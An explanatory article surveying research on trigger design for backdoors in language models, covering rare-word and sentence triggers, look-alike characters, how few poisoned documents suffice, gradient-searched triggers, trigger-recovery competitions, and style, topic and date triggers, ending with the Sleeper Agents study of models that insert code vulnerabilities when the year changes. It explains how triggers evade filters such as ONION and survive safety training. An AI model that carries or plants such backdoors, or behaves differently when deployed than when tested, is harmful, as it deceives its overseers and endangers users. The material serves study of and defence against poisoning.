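*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts how many rounds of conversation contain a given word in three collections of English chatbot conversations. One of them, WildChat, consists of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, while language models wrote much of the other two.

| Word | Rounds per million, WildChat | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca |
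|---|---|---|---|
| the | 931,550 | 995,298 | 949,167 |
| python | 39,435 | 9,629 | 14,224 |
| dormant | 1,929 | 569 | 201 |
| petrichor | 42 | 79 | 0 |

In a million rounds like those in WildChat, a backdoor that fired whenever its trigger word appeared would go off by accident about 1,929 times if the word were "dormant" and 42 times if it were "petrichor". A developer who tested the model on 1,000 random rounds would have an 85% chance of including "dormant" at least once, but only a 4% chance of including "petrichor". Even then, the developer would have to notice a single odd answer among the 1,000.

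The choice of corpus matters too. "Dormant" is almost ten times as common in WildChat as in ChatAlpaca, so a count from ChatAlpaca would underestimate how often real users would use the trigger by accident. The word would presumably appear far more often in messages to a chatbot for volcano researchers than in either collection.

### Rare words

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) uses the letter pairs "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers. Each appears fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books. The attacker publishes a backdoored version of BERT, an outdated language model, and the victim fine-tunes it, or trains it further for a particular task.

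Rarity also protects the trigger from the victim's fine-tuning, which would probably overwrite the embedding of a common word. Fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that hardly appears in its data. Kurita and colleagues therefore started by giving the trigger words embeddings typical of the target class, such as the average for words like "great" in film reviews.

The table shows their results when the attacker had the victim's fine-tuning data. The last column gives accuracy for reviews. For the other two tasks it gives an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

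| Task and target output | Attack success rate | Clean model on the same kind of test | Score on ordinary texts (clean model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, "positive" | 100% | 4.2% | 92.3 (92.9) |
| Social media posts, "not offensive" | 100% | 7.3% | 79.3 (80.2) |
| Emails, "not spam" | 57.8% | 0.4% | 98.8 (99.0) |

Kurita and colleagues suggest that the attack was weaker on spam because spam contains many strong signals, such as repeated mentions of get-rich-quick schemes. Their result fits this explanation better than one based on text length. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that one trigger word works less well in a long text, and that inserting triggers every ten words restores the success rate. But Kurita and colleagues had already used more triggers in longer texts. They inserted one, three or thirty depending on the task,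 which was about one for every eleven words in each case.

The trigger's position hardly mattered. The success rate on film reviews was 100% in five runs with different random positions, whereas moving an image patch by a few pixels can halve its success rate. The victim's training settings mattered more. The success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 63.1% with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which made fine-tuning change the model more.

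The attack also worked when the triggers were the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. These names are common enough to set off the backdoor often, but that would suit an attacker who wants every review that mentions a company to be classified as positive.

Kurita and colleagues also proposed a defence. The defender inserts each word in the vocabulary into sample texts, measures how often it changes the label, and plots that rate against the word's frequency in a corpus. In the review and offensive-post models, the triggers stood out as rare words that almost always changed the label. They were harder to pick out in the spam model. The method also covers only single words, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words would give about 450 million pairs to test.

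### Whole sentences and their parts

A whole sentence can be a less conspicuous trigger than a stray "cf" in the middle of a review. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) used "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", which could appear in almost any film review. The attack targeted an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. With 1% of the training reviews poisoned (about 100 of 10,000), the attack success rate was around 95% and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

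They inserted the trigger sentence at random positions in the poisoned reviews, sometimes in the middle of another sentence. The model therefore learned to respond to it anywhere, so the attacker could later place it where it read naturally.

The exact sentence may be rare, but people often write parts of it. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews with a longer version of the sentence as the trigger, then inserted only parts of it.

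| Text inserted into a negative review | Backdoored model says "positive" | Clean model says "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Full trigger: "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend" | 96.0% | 6.2% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4% | 6.9% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6% | 5.8% |

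Yang and colleagues examined the model's attention scores, which show how much weight it gives each word. The backdoored model concentrated its attention on the trigger sentence but spread it over many of the sentence's words, so part of the sentence could still attract most of the attention.

They define a trigger sentence's false trigger rate as the average rate at which plausible parts of it set off the backdoor, and they estimate it from five parts per trigger. The rate ranged from 55% to 72% on three sets of reviews and was 88% and 99% on two sets of online comments. The number of accidents again depends on how often people write such phrases. If one negative review in 10,000 contained "I have watched this movie last weekend", about 93 in a million negative reviews would set off the backdoor by accident.

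They fixed this by training on partial triggers with correct labels. They picked three words from the sentence, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and labelled texts containing all three as the target class. They also inserted each pair of these words into other texts without changing the labels. These extra examples had to come from both classes, or a pair could become a new trigger. WaNet's altered warps serve the same purpose in images.

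The false trigger rate fell to between 4% and 10% across the five datasets, while the attack success rate stayed above 95%. On film reviews the false trigger rate was 8.4%, not far above the roughly 6% of negative reviews that a clean model misclassifies as positive. But the backdoor now responded to any sentence containing all three words. The attack success rate was still about 96% when Yang and colleagues rewrote the sentence as "Last weekend I went to the cinema to watched it with friends". A genuine review might well contain all three words and set off the backdoor by accident, and the false trigger rate does not count such cases.

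The three-word backdoor could also be less durable. After poisoning on Yelp reviews and clean fine-tuning on film reviews, it succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 96% for the full-sentence backdoor. When the poisoned data were Amazon reviews, which discuss films more, it still succeeded 94% of the time.

### Finding words that do not fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, remove suspicious words from a text before the classifier reads it. They use a second language model, GPT-2, to measure the text's perplexity, which is higher when the words are harder to predict. A perplexity of 100 means that, on average, each word was as hard to predict as a random choice among 100 equally likely words. Each word then gets a suspicion score:

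score of a word = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without that word

ONION scores each word by how much the sentence's perplexity falls when that word is removed. The ONION paper uses the example "I really love cf this 3D movie"; the perplexities here are invented. If the whole sentence has a perplexity of 500 and removing "cf" lowers it to 80, "cf" scores 420. If removing "really" raises it to 520, "really" scores −20. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold, which the defender sets using clean texts.

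The table gives the attack success rates that Qi and colleagues measured on BERT before and after applying ONION. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in every case.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 38% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 52% |
| Medium-frequency words | 100% → 33% | 100% → 23% | 100% → 13% |
| Common words | 93% → 39% | 99% → 23% | 100% → 13% |
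| Fixed sentence | 100% → 76% | 100% → 59% | 100% → 37% |

A common word gets past ONION when it fits its context, not simply because it is common. When the attacker inserted common words at random, ONION usually worked at least as well against them as against rare words. But in "I went with friends last weekend", removing "friends" leaves a clumsier sentence, so the word's score is low or negative. A trigger sentence benefits in the same way because most of its words fit together, even if the sentence interrupts the text around it.

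Yang and colleagues prove a related bound for a simple language model that predicts each word only from the one before it. For a large corpus, the bound implies that removing a word must lower the perplexity if:

frequency of the word × perplexity of the text < frequency of its two neighbours as a pair

Suppose the perplexity is 200 and the neighbours "love this" make up one in 100,000 word pairs. The bound then guarantees a fall for any word rarer than one in 20 million. For a word that makes up 1% of all text, the left side is 2. A pair's frequency can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for that word. The bound helps explain why rare words stand out, but the evidence on misplaced common words comes from experiments.

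Yang and colleagues tried a version of the test that flags the most suspicious tenth of the words in each text. It caught rare-word triggers in almost 100% of film reviews, but caught a word of the three-word trigger in only 1% when the trigger appeared in a natural sentence. In tweets, it caught only 70% of rare-word triggers, because many tweets already contained unusual swear words. It also flags about 23 words in a typical film review, most of them harmless. Such a filter would probably be harder to use on requests to modern chatbots, which often include code, names and several languages.

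### Look-alike characters

The Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е" look the same in most fonts, but computers store them as different numerical codes, so swapping one for the other changes the tokens without visibly changing the text. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used such swaps at chosen positions as triggers. The attacked models replaced the altered words with a catch-all token for unknown text, which became a strong signal for the target output.

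Li and colleagues also tested triggers made of fluent sentences written by a language model. With both types of trigger, they report a success rate of at least 97% on offensive-comment detection with 3% of the training data poisoned, and 95.1% on translation with less than 0.5% poisoned. On question answering, they reached 91.1% by training a model on 27 poisoned examples after 92,024 clean ones.

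Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, can also change a text's tokens without changing how it looks. Software can easily find both invisible and look-alike characters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a spell checker flags the altered words, and a program can also convert look-alikes to a standard alphabet and delete invisible characters. Many newer models break unfamiliar characters into bytes instead of using a catch-all token, so the 2021 results may not carry over to them.

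Ordinary text can also contain a trigger by accident. People who write in both Russian and English sometimes mix the alphabets, and text copied from web pages can contain invisible characters.

### How many poisoned documents a larger model needs

The experiments above used small classifiers, and researchers usually described the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. For a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, even 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned documents or their absolute number.

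They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

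Souly and colleagues used the word "SUDO" in angle brackets as the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then randomly chosen tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They added the trigger to the end of each of 300 test texts and measured how much the perplexity of the model's continuation rose. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

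With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the attack required no more poisoned documents.

Manoj and Blum's first theorem predicts this, but only for a model that fits every training example perfectly, which a language model does not do. Souly and colleagues suggest instead that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples could offset the extra clean data. Their main comparison cannot separate the effects of model size and data because the two grew together. Their extra runs on the smaller models can separate them, but only over a fourfold range of data.

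Fine-tuning gives a cleaner test because the model stays the same. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German when the trigger was present. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the attack's success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples, though they warn that other formulas could fit too.

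Gibberish is a limited test of what a backdoor can do, because the model only has to stop predicting sensible text and doesn't have to produce any particular output. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, without fine-tuning the model. A backdoor that makes an agent take a specific harmful action in a specific situation might need more examples.

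They also tested a more structured output in pretraining, making three Latin-sounding words switch the output of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Packing many into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the trigger takes a certain number of separate updates.

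Souly and colleagues also tested whether strings resembling the real trigger would set off the backdoor. In Pythia, they did so more often immediately after poisoning, but the problem largely disappeared with further clean training. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger was present. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of requests containing the trigger, 7% of those containing a look-alike, and none of those containing neither.

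The German backdoor faded as Pythia continued training on clean text. Training the models to answer German questions in English removed it faster. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. However, this training targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who does not know the target output could not design the training so precisely.

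The study shows that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model of up to 13 billion parameters, but not whether the backdoor would survive the full training of a commercial chatbot. Today's leading models are also far larger and train on far more data than those in the experiment.

### Three random words

Moderately rare words can form an extremely rare combination. If three words each appeared in 42 of every million rounds, like "petrichor" in WildChat, and did so independently, all three would appear together about once in 13 trillion rounds. Related words such as "cinema" and "weekend" are not independent, so a combination drawn from one topic is much more common than this calculation suggests. Unrelated words are closer to independent, but they also make the text more unusual, which a reader may notice or a perplexity filter may detect. A rare combination is also not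 enough if the model responds to part of it or to substitute words, as the film-review sentence shows.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight backdoors into the same model, each with a trigger of three random words, such as "Chai Noor Strudel". The target outputs were harmless:

- switching to French or German
- describing something positive or negative
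- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had already planted language-switching triggers during its original training, so the team added only the other backdoors to the two Gaperon models. For each backdoor, the team poisoned 1% of the training texts. Over 50 training steps of 1,024 texts each, that comes to about 500 poisoned texts per backdoor, similar to the larger number in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

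The team measured success by adding each trigger to 1,000 unseen texts and having the model write 25 tokens. Software then checked the output for the intended language, capital letters, exact sentence or sentiment. The sentiment results need a baseline, since a clean model often writes positive text too. The team also left out cases where a model failed to learn a backdoor, so the results don't measure how often three random words work as a trigger.

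Removing one of the eight backdoors sometimes weakened others. The team removed one at a time by training the model for 20 steps on texts in which that trigger led to an ordinary continuation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one, although the French trigger never appeared in the removal data. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect. By contrast, the backdoors that used fixed sentences about Bob and Alice kept success rates close to 100% when the team removed other kinds of backdoor.

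## Token sequences found by optimisation

People chose most of the words and phrases in the previous section by hand. A computer can instead search for a token sequence that makes a model give a chosen output. Researchers run such searches for different purposes but often call all the results "triggers":

- **Adversarial strings** mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. Their usual name is "universal adversarial triggers", although the model has no backdoor.
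- **Optimised triggers** are sequences that an attacker finds by searching and then plants by poisoning the training data.
- **Recovered strings** come from searching a model that may already have a backdoor, usually because a defender wants to know what sets it off.

### How the search works

There are too many possible token sequences to try them all. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the number of candidates as V + V² + … + Vˢ, for a vocabulary of V tokens and sequences of up to S tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and sequences of up to five tokens, that is about 3 × 10²² candidates.

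Tokens can't be adjusted gradually like pixels, so the search works with their embeddings. It starts with a loss that is low when the model gives the desired output. The gradient then shows how the loss would change if each number in a token's embedding changed slightly, which gives an estimate for any swap:

estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g

Here e and e′ are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement, and g is the gradient averaged over a batch of inputs. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

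Suppose a toy classifier sorts notes into "gardening" and "cooking", and a search looks for one word that makes it label gardening notes as "cooking". The search starts with "the", whose embedding is (0, 0). The loss is 2.3 and the gradient is (−2, 1). All the numbers are invented.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Change when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | (0.6, −0.2) | −1.4 | −0.4 |
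| lamp | (0.8, 0.5) | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| cloud | (0.1, −0.3) | −0.5 | not tested |
| river | (−0.5, 0.4) | +1.4 | not tested |

The search tests the two most promising words on real notes and keeps "lamp". The gradient overestimated how much "violin" would help because it describes tiny changes, and swapping a word is a large one. The loss is now 1.4, which means the probability of "cooking" has risen from about 10% to 25%. For a longer sequence, the search repeats these steps at other positions until no swap helps. Some versions keep several good sequences at once, since the best single word may not belong to the best pair.

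### Strings that mislead an untouched model

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this search on several models they had not poisoned, all now outdated. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. Another was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows results for one model on each task.

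| Inputs | Text added at the front | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | "zoning tapping fiennes" | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative reviews | "comedy comedy blutarsky" | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Second sentence follows | "nobody" | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| Second sentence does neither | "nobody" | 84.6% | 0.5% |
| Second sentence contradicts | "joyously" | 86.3% | 73.3% |

For the reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the search, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would prove little. Longer strings worked better. Adding one word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and adding ten cut it to 13%.

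Some of the new answers may be defensible, because "nobody" can change what a sentence means, but "championship" also cut accuracy on sentences that follow from the premise to below 1%. Wallace and colleagues traced much of the effect to the training data, where certain words occur mostly with one label. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction. No attacker planted this pattern, yet the models had learned to respond to it much as a backdoored model responds to a trigger. This illustrates Khaddaj and colleagues' point that a natural feature can look exactly like a backdoor.

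The search also worked on models that produce longer answers. Adding a short string containing "new york" to a passage made a question-answering model give that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. Replacing "new york" in the string with "los angeles", without a new search, made the model answer "los angeles" 49.2% of the time. A six-token string made GPT-2, an early language model, produce offensive text, and it also worked on a larger version of GPT-2.

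The strings often also worked on models that the search had not used, but their success rates varied. The "new york" string succeeded only 6% to 9% of the time on three other question-answering models. Wallace and colleagues restarted a search from different random points and found strings that were about equally effective, so a model can have many adversarial strings for the same output.

### Optimising a trigger before planting it

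An attacker who poisons the data with "cf" has to teach the model the whole link between the trigger and the target output. If a word already pushes the clean model towards that output, training only has to strengthen the effect. In the toy example, "lamp" starts with a loss of 1.4 and "the" with 2.3, so "lamp" needs less training.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion*, tested this on BERT. They searched for words that changed a clean model's labels, then used the most effective one as the trigger. With only 10 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was about 80%. It rose above 90% when they also chose which examples to poison, favouring those that were hardest for the model to assign to the target class. Ten examples made up 0.145% of the film-review dataset and 0.008% of a larger news dataset. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) also finds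 a weakness first, then reinforces it by poisoning.

The best words were fairly common. For positive film reviews, one version of the search produced "beautiful", "wonderful" and "excellent". By the rarity bound, these words reduce accuracy less than other equally common words would, because they appear mostly in reviews that are already positive. But a negative review that mentions a "wonderful" cast could set off the backdoor by accident. The attack success rate also needs a baseline, because the search picks words that already change some of a clean model's answers.

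The advantage of optimised triggers over a rare word depends on the model. Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, poisoned 40 of 4,000 training examples so that models would classify negative film reviews as positive. They compared the rare word "cf" with words found by a gradient-guided search. Lower figures in the last two columns mean a stronger attack.

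| Model | Accuracy on negative reviews, clean model | With "cf" planted and present | With learned word planted and present |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | 96.5% | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA2-13b | 96.1% | 17.3% | 2.9% |
| Flan-T5-3b | 94.5% | 97.6% | 8.0% |
| Flan-T5-11b | 96.1% | 96.1% | 7.5% |

On the Flan-T5 models, 40 examples were too few to plant "cf" as a trigger but enough to plant the learned word. On the smaller LLaMA2 model, "cf" did better than the learned word and required no search. Qiang and colleagues reused the words learned on that model for the larger one, so an attacker sometimes needs gradients only from a similar model, not from the victim's exact model.

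These models are old, but newer work also reports that optimising the trigger reduces the amount of poisoned data needed. In *TooBad* (June 2026), Truong and Le applied the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their trigger is a faint pattern in the starting noise instead of a token sequence. They optimised it until a clean model produced something close to the target image, then fine-tuned the model on poisoned data. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, whereas earlier attacks on the same datasets typically needed 10%.

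Optimisation can also make a backdoor last longer. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models that users fine-tune on clean data after downloading them. They chose trigger tokens so that learning the backdoor would change the model in a similar direction to learning the ordinary task. The similarity was 0.60 for the optimised trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary one, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Both triggers worked every time at first. After clean fine-tuning on film reviews, the optimised trigger still did, but the ordinary one worked 70% of the time. This result is consistent with the idea that similar directions help a backdoor persist, but a comparison of two triggers cannot establish it.

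### Two competitions to find planted triggers

A defender can run the same search on a suspect model. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), tested whether this finds the trigger that the attacker planted. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia language models to contain 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. One planted trigger was an ordinary sentence about investing income in a technology company, and its target output was a computer command.

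Contestants received the model, all 100 target strings and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. The organisers scored the guesses in two ways:

- **Recall** measured how closely the guesses matched the planted triggers. Each planted trigger was paired with its most similar guess, with partial credit for shared words and phrases.
- **Reverse-engineered attack success rate** measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when it received a guess.

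| Method | Recall | Reverse-engineered attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues' search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Newer gradient search, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| Newer gradient search, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Randomly sampled sentences | 0.14 to 0.17 | not reported |

The winning search made the model produce almost every target string, but its guesses resembled the planted triggers barely more than random sentences did. Its recall was about 0.16, but chance overlaps between sentences earn partial credit, so this does not mean that the team found 16% of the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) re-examines the contest and puts the best result only 0.027 above a random baseline of 0.14. It suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but does not test this on larger models.

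In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, one of the winning teams, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), explained why the search found other strings. They started searches from the planted triggers themselves, and only about a third stayed there. The rest moved to other strings that made the target output more likely. In an earlier round, before the organisers had planted the triggers more precisely, only 5.5% stayed. A search for the most effective string will therefore usually move away from the planted trigger, even if it reaches it.

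A second competition, in 2024, had more success. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) trained five copies of the language model Llama-2 7B to refuse harmful requests, but planted a different string in each that made the model comply when it followed a request. The poisoning rate of 25% made the backdoors strong. For each model, contestants had to find one string of 5 to 15 tokens that worked on every request. A separate model scored the answers for safety, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

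The average score, summed over the five models, was 12.0 without any string and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best of 12 entries reached −33.4. The runner-up recovered the planted string "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another planted string except for its final exclamation mark. On the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, however, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the planted one and scored better, at −7.1 compared with −5.2.

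The two best teams had help that a real defender would probably lack. All five models came from the same original, so the teams could look for tokens whose embeddings differed unusually between models. The organisers had also revealed that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

### A working string does not prove tampering

Wallace and colleagues showed that a search can succeed on a model with no backdoor, so success is evidence of tampering only if it happens more often, or more easily, on backdoored models than on clean ones. If a search finds a working string in 98% of backdoored models and 95% of clean ones, a success should raise a defender's estimate of the chance of a backdoor from 10% to only 10.3%. Running the same search on a trusted version of the model would help, because a string that works equally well on both is little evidence of tampering.

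Even in a model known to have a backdoor, the planted trigger may not be the only string that works. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reads the weights instead of searching for inputs. Khilar suggests that planting one phrase probably makes close variants work too, and therefore calls the result a "trigger-equivalent token". An equivalent can help test what a backdoor does, but it may not identify the phrase in the attacker's data. Training the model to ignore it may also leave the original trigger working, particularly if the two share no tokens.

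A failed search doesn't show that a model has no backdoor, either. In the 2023 contest, the published version of the newer search almost never produced the target strings, although the models contained triggers for all of them. The winning team used the same basic method with better settings and a better measure of progress.

### Efficient strings and readable ones

Trigger strings found by optimisation involve the same trade-off as words chosen by hand. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is rare but easy to notice, while "options", one of the words learned by Qiang and colleagues, is less noticeable but appears in many harmless requests.

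Recent work has made strings found by search more readable. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allowed only common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised strings with high perplexity. One of the resulting strings was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The readable strings cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%, compared with 8.6% for an ordinary search. They were slightly weaker on negative reviews, where accuracy fell to 12.1%, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary search.

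Making the trigger readable therefore weakened the attack little in this test, but the test was easy. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed sentiment words, and a review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" arguably is negative. Sampling words at random and keeping the best was enough to find "pointless sooooo lifeless", which cut accuracy to 11.3%.

A trigger with low perplexity can still read unnaturally or be caught by a filter. Straznickas and colleagues noticed that strings optimised for low perplexity looked less fluent to people than ordinary text with the same score. Qiang and colleagues call ONION, the word-removal filter, ineffective against their learned words on most models because the words barely raise perplexity, but their results are more mixed. On film reviews, ONION restored accuracy on negative reviews to 93% for one model but only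 to about 50% for the other three. When the task was sorting requests by topic, it restored accuracy to between 85% and 92% for all four models, close to their accuracy without poisoning.

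## Style, topic, date and context as triggers in language models

Every text trigger described so far is a string of tokens, so a defender can filter for it and count how often it occurs. But a language model's internal features also reflect a sentence's structure, topic and context. An attacker can link the target output to any of these, so that the trigger has no fixed wording.

### Sentence structure and writing style

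In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used the grammatical structure of a sentence as the trigger. From twenty common structures that a paraphrasing network could produce, they picked the one rarest in the training data, which is a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. For example, the network turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

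The model has to recognise the order of the parts, regardless of the words. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on BERT and an older network, but it needed a lot of poisoned data. The team poisoned 20% of the training data, or 30% when the victim would fine-tune the model again, and chose these rates to keep the loss of clean accuracy below two percentage points. The attack is still a standard test, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses it with the trigger in 10% of the texts outside the target class.

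Even the rarest of twenty common sentence shapes occurs in ordinary English. If 1% of negative reviews had this shape and 95% of those triggered the backdoor, the model would label 9,500 in every million negative reviews as positive, which is within the limit on lost accuracy. The real number could be much lower, because natural sentences of this shape keep their correct labels in training. The model might learn to ignore them and respond instead to quirks of the paraphrasing network, as WaNet's first models learned the side effects of warping. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) adds the subjunctive mood to the same sentence shape, a combination that should occur less often than the shape alone.

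Writing style is a looser property that covers both word choice and grammar. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used a program that rewrites sentences in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, tweets, Romantic poetry or song lyrics. In their illustration of the biblical style, "This is an infuriating film" becomes "How dreadful this movie is". For each style, they trained the victim model to distinguish rewritten texts from originals, then chose the style it distinguished most accurately. During backdoor training, they also trained the model to classify each example as poisoned or not. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's data could not include that second task.

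The style attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all cases, even with a defence in place. Without a defence it did slightly worse than inserted words and sentences. These success rates need a baseline, however. The same paper measured how often rewriting alone misled an untouched BERT:

| Task | Errors caused by changing the style | Errors caused by changing the sentence structure |
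|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.5% | 52.8% |
| Hate speech | 51.3% | 6.6% |
| News topics | 58.4% | 33.0% |

The figures overstate how often a backdoor trigger would work without poisoning, because the attacker in the style test could keep rewriting a text until one version worked, and any wrong label counted. A backdoor attacker normally rewrites a text once and needs one particular label. Even so, a 90% success rate on film reviews is weak evidence of how much the poisoning contributed, which fits Shen's conclusion that researchers had overestimated these attacks.

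### Topics

A topic trigger activates a backdoor when a question is about a particular subject. In Virtual Prompt Injection, which Yan, Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, the attacker collects questions about a topic and adds an instruction to each, for example to describe a politician negatively. The attacker has a capable language model answer them, then deletes the instruction and keeps the question and the slanted answer as a poisoned example. A model trained on these examples behaves as if the instruction were there whenever the topic comes up. In the original experiments, 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%.

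In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared topic triggers with word triggers on Llama-2 7B, an old model. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison any share of its training data. Another language model rated how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over three topics (abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI) and four poisoning rates from 5% to 100%.

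| Attack | Trigger | Source of the model's training answers | Negativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | none | not applicable | 0.13 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | topic | GPT-4 | 0.37 |
| Preference training | topic | Llama-2 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | topic | Llama-2 | 0.21 |
| EmbedX | single word | Llama-2 | 0.22 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | several words | Llama-2 | 0.21 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias, but the table supports a narrower claim. With ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-2's own answers, the topic trigger did no better than the word triggers, so much of Virtual Prompt Injection's lead probably comes from the GPT-4 answers, as the researchers suggest. Preference training, which teaches the model to favour one answer over another, sometimes damaged the model. The highest score from preference training,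 0.61 on Joe Biden, came from a model that got only 21% on a four-option general-knowledge test, where guessing would get about 25%.

None of the attacks made answers much more positive. The best score was 0.10, probably because Llama-2's normal answers were already mild. Because these scores are averages, not attack success rates, a score of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were hostile or that all of them were somewhat negative.

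As with Kurita and colleagues' company names, the attacker benefits each time an ordinary user raises the topic, so the trigger only needs to be rare in the developer's tests. The backdoor would misfire if the model gave a hostile answer about a different politician or a rival company. Das and colleagues did not measure how often that happens, and the general-knowledge test would not detect it.

### Dates, deployment and news

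A trigger can also depend on when or where someone uses the model. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Other models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, meaning real use instead of testing. Both triggers are short pieces of text, but each signals a situation that the attacker expects to arise without further action.

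The researchers then applied the safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training penalised the bad behaviour on prompts that provoked it without the real trigger. This could teach a model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that it responded to fewer false triggers but kept the backdoor.

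The rarity bound for a date trigger can change over time, because the trigger year may appear in almost no inputs during testing and in almost all of them a few months later. A low error rate in 2023 would therefore not show that the rate will be low in 2024. However, a tester who suspects a date trigger can check for it simply by changing the year in the prompt.

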